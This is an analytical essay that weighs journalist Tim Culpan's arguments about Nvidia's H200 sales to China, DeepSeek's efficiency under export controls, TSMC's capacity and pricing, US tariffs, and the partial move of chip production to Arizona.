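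Culpan's wider point about design is stronger than his example. Alibaba is an approved buyer of the H200 and also designs chips. Wang and Delach note that in early 2026, while Nvidia was waiting for clarity on its licences, Alibaba released the Zhenwu 810E, a high-end AI chip for training and inference. A company like that can use Nvidia's chips to train models that help its engineers lay out, check and program a replacement. It is hard to tell from outside how much difference this makes. If an Alibaba or Huawei design team finished a chip noticeably sooner after getting H200s, that would be evidence for Culpan's point. For cuLitho, the evidence would be a Chinese foundry delaying production because it lacked the computing power to prepare masks.

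### China's chip programme before and after the bans

Culpan's third and most emphatic objection was that lack of access to foreign chips "was never a spur" for China's semiconductor industry. China had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips over at least 25 years, he wrote, and had set its course "long before China even knew who Nvidia was".

Culpan is almost literally right about the dates. In 1990, three years before Huang and his partners founded Nvidia, the Chinese government began Project 908, a programme to build a modern chip factory. SMIC was founded in 2000. In 2014 Beijing created a national chip fund of about $22 billion, and the following year its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for replacing imported technology. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, four years before Washington restricted the A100. Culpan's "hundreds of billions" is harder to check.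 The national fund and its 2019 successor total roughly $51 billion, and the rest would have to come from local governments, state banks and private investors, whose spending is hard to add up.

The 2019 fund also supports Culpan's argument less than it appears to. Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, several months before Beijing set up the second fund. Comparing spending before and after 2022 therefore doesn't cleanly test whether denial matters. The 2014 spending is better evidence that China didn't need an American ban to get started.

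Starting early doesn't rule out speeding up later, though. Culpan wrote that cutting China off "can only stifle" its effort, but then conceded that not being able to buy Nvidia's chips "may raise the temperature a little". These statements are easier to reconcile if one separates restrictions on chipmaking from restrictions on finished chips. Keeping lithography machines from SMIC directly makes it harder to manufacture chips, whereas keeping finished Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance doesn't affect SMIC's factories and gives Chinese chip designers a customer who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Culpan's main example is Huawei, which lost access to American technology and TSMC's factories as well as to some finished chips. Its case is mostly about the ability to make chips, while the H200 decision is about the sale of finished ones.

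Culpan also answered an argument about private companies with evidence about the state. Beijing had been paying for Chinese chips for years without persuading companies such as ByteDance and Tencent to rely on them. Export controls gave those companies a commercial reason to try. Cambricon, one of the suppliers Culpan names, reported revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times the figure a year earlier. The H20 was banned in April, so the timing is consistent with lost Nvidia sales going to local rivals, though Cambricon started from very little and a boom in AI spending would have helped it anyway.

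The largest gap in the column is that Culpan never answers the central claim in the strongest case for selling, which is that those lost sales fund the research and factories of Chinese competitors. Evidence that China wanted independence before 2022 doesn't show who collects the money now. Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* suggests that H200 sales could slow the Chinese effort. Some of the strongest support for that view comes from official Chinese newspapers, where Wang and Delach found writers worrying that imported chips would crowd out domestic ones just when local suppliers needed scale, experience in real data centres and feedback from users. A July 2025 interview in People's Daily warned that CUDA was a way to lock customers in. Beijing's idea of a quota of domestic chips for every H200 order makes sense only if officials share the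 worry.

Culpan could reasonably have answered that the prices in October 2026 imply a shortage so severe that Huawei can sell everything it makes, whatever Nvidia ships. And $2.4 billion of Nvidia sales in a quarter looks modest next to Beijing's support for the chip industry, which Wang and Delach put at up to $70 billion. Subsidies replace lost revenue better than they replace lost user feedback, because engineers at firms such as Cambricon learn more from demanding customers than from extra funding. On balance, the answer holds as long as the shortage lasts, but weakens as Chinese factories expand.

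Chinese chipmakers' order books would be much better evidence on this question than the history of Chinese industrial policy. If ByteDance and Tencent bought less from Huawei and Cambricon after the H200s arrived in August, and those suppliers then trimmed their research or factory plans, the strongest argument for selling is right that Nvidia's sales take money from its Chinese rivals. If the orders held up, Culpan is right. But so few H200s were delivered that even complete figures for 2026 might not show much either way.

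### What DeepSeek proves about the curbs

Ten months before the H200 column, in Culpium's *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley*, Culpan called "asinine" the argument that chip controls were backfiring because scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. DeepSeek's cheap and capable models had persuaded many commentators of this.

Culpan attributed this to DeepSeek's origin in High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades on statistical patterns. Such a fund makes money by finding inefficiencies and keeping computer and staff costs down, and Culpan thought DeepSeek had brought the same habits to AI. He cited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had told the Chinese technology site 36Kr how one of the company's main inventions came about. A young researcher had been summarising how existing models handle attention, the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones, and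 suddenly thought of an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. The result, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data a model must keep about earlier text, which saves memory.

That example supports Culpan's argument more than he suggested. The H800 had the same memory as the unrestricted H100, so the invention didn't work around the cuts Nvidia had made to the chip to satisfy Washington. It still helps a company short of chips of any kind, but it would also help a rich American company.

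Liang also said that DeepSeek's problem "has never been money, but the ban on high-end chips". Culpan asked why, if the curbs had inspired DeepSeek's efficiency, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance hadn't done the same thing earlier under the same restrictions. He put it down to their size and hierarchy, which made them more like OpenAI or Google than like a hedge fund. The comparison shows that restrictions alone weren't enough to produce a DeepSeek, but they could still have contributed at a company that already had the right habits.

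The best reply is an engineering argument from Ben Thompson, whose steel-man format Culpan later borrowed. In a January 2025 Stratechery article, Thompson argued that many of DeepSeek's design choices made sense only for a team limited to H800s. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes those choices. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 256 small specialist networks and send each token to eight of them. The specialists sit on different GPUs, so data travels between chips constantly, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. The engineers overlapped communication with calculation and sent each token to at most four servers. They also reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for managing the traffic, and wrote some of the code for this in a lower-level language than CUDA.

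Not all of this was a response to the US limit, which slowed the links between GPUs inside a server. The network between servers, which ran at 50 gigabytes per second according to the V3 report, was no slower than the ones many American labs used with their H100s. The four-server limit reduces traffic on that network, so it would have been a good idea anyway. DeepSeek's engineers described a clearer response to the US limit in a follow-up paper in May 2025. They had avoided tensor parallelism, a common training method that splits each layer's calculation across several GPUs, because the H800's slower links made it inefficient.

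Thompson is right that the curbs changed how DeepSeek built V3, and Culpan's account leaves that out. But the curbs backfired only if they left DeepSeek better off, and I don't know of any evidence that they did.

DeepSeek's engineers worked to recover performance that an H100 would have given them without that work, and Liang wanted more chips throughout. The techniques that help everyone are public, so American labs with better hardware can use them too. The argument that export controls backfired would look much stronger if DeepSeek's efficiency work slowed once it could buy unrestricted chips, or if internal records showed that the team pursued its most valuable ideas only because of the H800's limits.

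### How far the objections apply to the H20

All three objections in the December column concern the H200, and some apply to the H20 better than others. The first is at least as strong for the H20, given Beijing's hostility to that chip. The third is about denying China chips in general, so it applies to any chip. The cuLitho argument, already weak, is weaker for a chip with as little computing power as the H20, and calling that chip one of the "powerful digital weapons" is a stretch.

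The argument about funding rivals is stronger for the H20. In July 2026 The Information reported that Beijing was willing to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne. The H20 does inference well, so it competes more directly with what Huawei and Cambricon are trying to sell, while giving China less help with training frontier models. Someone could accept everything Culpan wrote about the H200 and still think that Washington should have kept allowing sales of the H20.

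Leicht concedes, however, that H20s could free better chips for training. It would be useful to compare Chinese companies' orders for local inference chips in early 2025, when Nvidia was still selling billions of dollars' worth of H20s, with their orders after the April ban, allowing for how fast demand was growing anyway.

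## Nvidia's dependence on TSMC and Taiwan's server makers

Nvidia designs its AI GPUs, TSMC manufactures them, mostly in Taiwan, and Taiwanese companies build most of the servers that hold them. The H200s that Trump agreed to let China buy therefore depend on the same suppliers as the chips American customers are waiting for. Culpan has covered these suppliers for most of his career and relies mainly on his own sources when he writes about them.

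### From wafer to rack

Culpan's September 2024 Culpium article *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* described how Nvidia's partners would build the GB200, which combines Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with its Grace central processor. TSMC makes the chips on silicon wafers using its 4-nanometre process. At a different site, it then joins the GPUs to stacks of high-bandwidth memory using an advanced packaging method called CoWoS. This method places processor and memory side by side on a thin base layer with very fine wiring, so data travels only millimetres between them.

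The packaged chips go to module makers, which mount them on circuit boards. Culpan expected Foxconn Industrial Internet, a Foxconn subsidiary listed in Shanghai, to be among the largest module makers. One board, Bianca, carries one Grace CPU and two Blackwell GPUs. Server makers, chiefly Foxconn and Quanta, then install the boards in a rack with power, cooling and cabling. The larger version of the server holds 36 Bianca boards, with 72 GPUs in total. Culpan reported that all early assembly would take place in Taiwan and might also begin in Mexico and Texas in 2025.

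Packaging problems had already delayed the GB200. The new version of CoWoS tended to warp, so Nvidia and TSMC had to rework the design and manufacturing. Culpan's sources told him that racks would ship in early December, only about a month late. That was too optimistic about volume, because the racks were hard to assemble, and leaks and overheating held back large deliveries until the spring of 2025.

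Nvidia agrees each sale directly with a cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle, but sends the chips to the server maker. Culpan wrote that Wiwynn of Taiwan and Luxshare of China both wanted to build GB200 servers, but first had to win a customer to whom Nvidia had allocated chips. Nvidia also depends on the server makers to deliver a working rack, but it has the stronger position because it can choose among several of them.

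Nvidia has no such choice with TSMC. In 2025 TSMC had 69.9 percent of the world foundry market and Samsung, in second place, had 7.2 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Those figures include simple chips, and TSMC's lead in advanced ones is larger.

In March 2026 Culpan launched the Culpium AI Supply Chain Index, which adds up the monthly revenue of 35 Taiwanese suppliers. He told Ghost Island Media that he sorts them into four groups: companies that build and equip factories, chip companies, makers of modules and power supplies, and server assemblers. Some are not typical technology companies. King Slide, for instance, belongs to a trade that once made drawer rails for furniture and now makes rails for heavy server trays. The index is a quick guide to demand because Taiwan requires listed companies to report sales every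 month. It is a weaker guide to where the work happens, since a Taiwanese company's revenue can come from a factory in Mexico or Houston.

### Nvidia overtakes Apple

Culpan reported in Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* that by January 2026 Apple was struggling to get enough production capacity from TSMC. His sources and his own analysis suggested that Nvidia had probably passed Apple as TSMC's largest customer in at least one or two quarters of 2025. He thought Nvidia might also have been the largest customer for the full year, and almost certainly would be in 2026. TSMC's finance chief wouldn't discuss it.

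TSMC's annual report, published a few months later, mostly settled which company was its largest customer. TSMC doesn't name its biggest customers, but the report lists a Customer A, whose share of revenue rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 19 percent in 2025, and a Customer B, whose share fell from 22 to 17 percent. Customer A's purchases roughly doubled to NT$727 billion (about $23 billion), while Customer B's rose by 3 percent. Culpan had estimated that Apple's product sales would grow 3.6 percent and Nvidia's total sales 62 percent, so A is almost certainly Nvidia and B Apple. Huang has also said publicly that Nvidia is now TSMC's largest customer, TechSpot reported. If so, Nvidia led over 2025 as a whole, and Culpan's main estimate was cautious. The annual totals don't show which quarters he had right.

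Customer A accounted for about 41 percent of TSMC's growth in 2025, but TSMC still gets four-fifths of its revenue from other companies. Culpan thinks Apple will stay important to TSMC for at least another decade because Apple's products come from a dozen or more TSMC factories. Nvidia's orders, by contrast, are concentrated on the newest processes and depend on a boom that he expects to slow.

### Whether TSMC builds too slowly

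The analyst Benedict Evans had described TSMC as "unwilling/unable to expand capacity fast enough" for Nvidia's orders. Culpan called this wrong and unfair. He calculated that Nvidia's capital spending in 2024 was 2.5 percent of its revenue, compared with 15 percent at Google's parent, Alphabet, and over 33 percent at TSMC. Depreciation, the yearly charge for buildings and machines as they age, made up 45 percent of TSMC's cost of revenue and 5.7 percent of Nvidia's.

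A new chip factory takes two to three years to build. If demand for AI falls in the meantime, Nvidia can order fewer wafers, but TSMC will already have paid for the machines. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about spending $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026.

Nvidia takes on risk because it commits to buying chips before delivering them to customers, which is partly why the H20 ban was so costly. But it can afford such losses. Culpan calculated that Nvidia could have written off its entire inventory in October 2025 and still had a gross margin close to TSMC's.

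Ben Thompson made the critics' case the same month in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. He agreed with Culpan that TSMC was behaving rationally, but objected that its caution was costing other companies sales. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT set off a rush to build data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were telling investors that they couldn't meet demand, and Wei admitted that his customers' customers had named TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck. The sales these companies lose never appear in their accounts. Thompson thinks that TSMC will take more risk only if it fears losing orders to Intel or Samsung, and that its customers should help make one of those companies a real alternative.

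Culpan's figure for TSMC's capital spending, 33 percent of revenue, is much higher than Nvidia's but low by TSMC's own standards. In 2021 TSMC spent about $30 billion against revenue of about $57 billion, or more than half. In 2025 it spent $41 billion against revenue of $122 billion, and it planned to spend roughly a third of expected revenue in 2026. TSMC has been expanding in step with its sales, while the critics wanted it to build ahead of them. Culpan's figures explain TSMC's caution but don't show that it built enough.

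### Tariffs and American factories

In early 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of up to 100 percent on Taiwanese chips, partly to bring production to the United States. That February, in Culpium's *How a TSMC Tax Would be a FAFO Move for the US*, Culpan argued that the tariff would mostly hurt American companies.

According to US import data that Culpan examined, the United States bought about $10 billion of stand-alone chips from Taiwan in 2024, along with $22.6 billion of goods in the category that includes GPUs and modules, and $23.6 billion of wholly or partly assembled systems. A tariff on stand-alone chips would not have covered most of this trade, including Nvidia's AI products, which usually arrive as modules or systems. A broader tariff would have raised the cost of parts for the server factories that Taiwanese companies were planning in Texas, and might have driven the work to Mexico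 or back to Taiwan. TSMC would have suffered least, because it was already short of packaging capacity and its customers had no alternative supplier.

Culpan overstated one example when he wrote that a 100 percent tariff would force Intel to double the price of a $256 processor. Importers normally pay a tariff on the declared value of the goods, and Intel pays TSMC much less for a chip than it charges for the finished product. His broader point doesn't depend on that example, and the data-centre exemption in Trump's January 2026 tariff avoids much of the damage he had described.

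Culpan also guessed that Trump really wanted TSMC to promise more investment in the US. A month later, TSMC added $100 billion to its plans, for a total of $165 billion. Around June 2026, Culpan told Ghost Island Media that another pledge would take the total above $200 billion within months. By late July it was $265 billion, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). He also predicted that Washington would probably force TSMC to spin off its Arizona business in the long term, but TSMC still owned all of it at the end of 2025.

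Culpan doubts that the money will make the United States independent, and he called it fallacious to think that even moving all of TSMC's chip production to Arizona would do so. In the interview he said that Taiwanese companies do almost every step of making an AI server and can do nearly all of it in Taiwan. He said that wafers made in Arizona "get put on a Boeing" and sent to Taiwan for testing, cutting and packaging.

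He is right about the flights. When TSMC made some of its first GB300 GPUs, the successors to those in the GB200, in Arizona in July 2026, it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, Saleem reported. This will take years to change:

- Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to start production at its Arizona site in early 2028 and to work with TSMC on chips for Apple and Nvidia, according to Manufacturing Dive.
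- TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June 2026 to expand American packaging and testing (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026)).
- In September Amkor raised its planned investment to $12 billion, because customers had already committed to more space than the first phase would provide. It expects to finish the second phase by the end of 2029.
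- TSMC plans to open its own first packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, TrendForce reported.

Culpan expected packaging to reach the United States within a few years, so none of this contradicts him. His claim that mounting chips on boards and the work that follows would stay in Asia is weaker. Earlier in the same interview, he mentioned that Foxconn had recently said it makes more AI servers in the United States than anywhere else. He gave no figures, and the comparison depends on what counts as making a server, since a factory can fit imported boards into racks. But Saleem also lists a Foxconn base for GB300 servers in Houston and a Wistron assembly line in Dallas. The United States can already make some of the chips and assemble the racks, and the largest gap is in the steps between those two stages.

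Culpan also expects the United States to end up with only a low to middling single-digit percentage of TSMC's capacity, even after TSMC builds everything it has announced. That range fits 2025, when TSMC's purchases from its Arizona subsidiary equalled about 2 percent of group revenue, but it looks too low as a forecast. At the end of 2025, about 14 percent of TSMC's long-term assets, mainly factories and equipment, were in the United States, although only one of its Arizona factories was producing chips. Two more are due to receive their equipment in late 2026 and September 2027, and TSMC has begun preparing the site for a fourth, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

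American factories cost more to build, so 14 percent of the assets doesn't mean 14 percent of the capacity. But Wei said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. Culpan's percentage also covers TSMC's old processes, which matter little to Nvidia.

Full independence is very hard to achieve, and even Taiwan lacks it. Its chipmakers need lithography machines from the Netherlands, much of the memory in Nvidia's packages comes from South Korea, and the island imports almost all its energy, which Culpan calls a national security problem. If the United States could build even a fifth of its AI servers without Taiwan, it would still need Taiwan, as he says, but a blockade of the island would do the country less harm.

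### What this means for sales to China

CSIS and TechInsights pointed out that H200s for China may displace chips for other customers, because TSMC can't meet demand. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026. The H200 and Blackwell's B200 are made with versions of the same TSMC process, and a B200 contains two large pieces of silicon, each about the size of the single one in an H200. The silicon in the stored H200s could therefore have made roughly 300,000 B200s. If memory was the scarcer part, the number of B200s forgone would be higher. An H200 has six stacks of memory and a B200 has eight, so the memory in the stored chips would have been enough for about 450,000 B200s.

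The H200s have a combined total processing performance of about 9.5 billion. The B200s would have had 10.8 billion or 16.2 billion, depending on which part was in short supply. Other customers would therefore have lost more computing power than China stood to gain. China has not yet gained that computing power because the H200s are in a warehouse.

This assumes that Nvidia could have used the capacity for all those H200s to make Blackwell chips instead. The capacity argument was strong in 2026 but will probably weaken because, as Culpan wrote in his January article, TSMC usually builds a new factory for each new process and keeps the old one running. As American customers move to Rubin, which uses a newer process, the lines that make H200s should have spare capacity, though memory could still be short. That spare capacity hadn't appeared by July 2026, when TSMC was still adding GB300 production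 on the 4-nanometre process in Arizona.

Thompson's *TSMC Risk* cites the dependence on Taiwan as a reason to sell Nvidia's chips to China. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared H200 exports to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, Thompson replied that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories that Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. He argued that if the United States alone had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC. To give China a reason not to, Thompson would let Nvidia sell it chips and let Huawei use TSMC's factories, but stop sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese foundries.

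Dependence on Taiwan's chips would deter an attack only if China needed a continuing supply. GPUs it already owns would keep working after TSMC was gone, so a big stockpile of H200s could even make an attack less damaging to China. Beijing is also holding back imports, partly to avoid the dependence Thompson hopes for. Access to TSMC would tie Huawei much more closely to Taiwan, but it would also give Huawei far better chips and make it a stronger rival to Nvidia. In both Huang's argument and the steel-man, Nvidia's sales to China are meant to prevent that. Thompson's argument is most persuasive if the United States is close to a decisive lead in AI and Beijing believes that it is.

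Culpan draws neither link. Capacity isn't among the objections in his H200 column, and his January article on the shortage doesn't mention sales to China. In the interview he found it "scary" that Trump sees Taiwan as a bargaining chip, but he was discussing tariffs and Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. Surprisingly, he leaves out the capacity argument, which comes from the field he knows best and would have supported his case much better than cuLitho. Thompson's argument would be more awkward for him, since anyone who thinks the United States will always need Taiwan has to care whether chip sales make the island safer. His H200 column suggests his likely answer, that if China replaces foreign suppliers as soon as it can, it won't depend on Taiwan for long.
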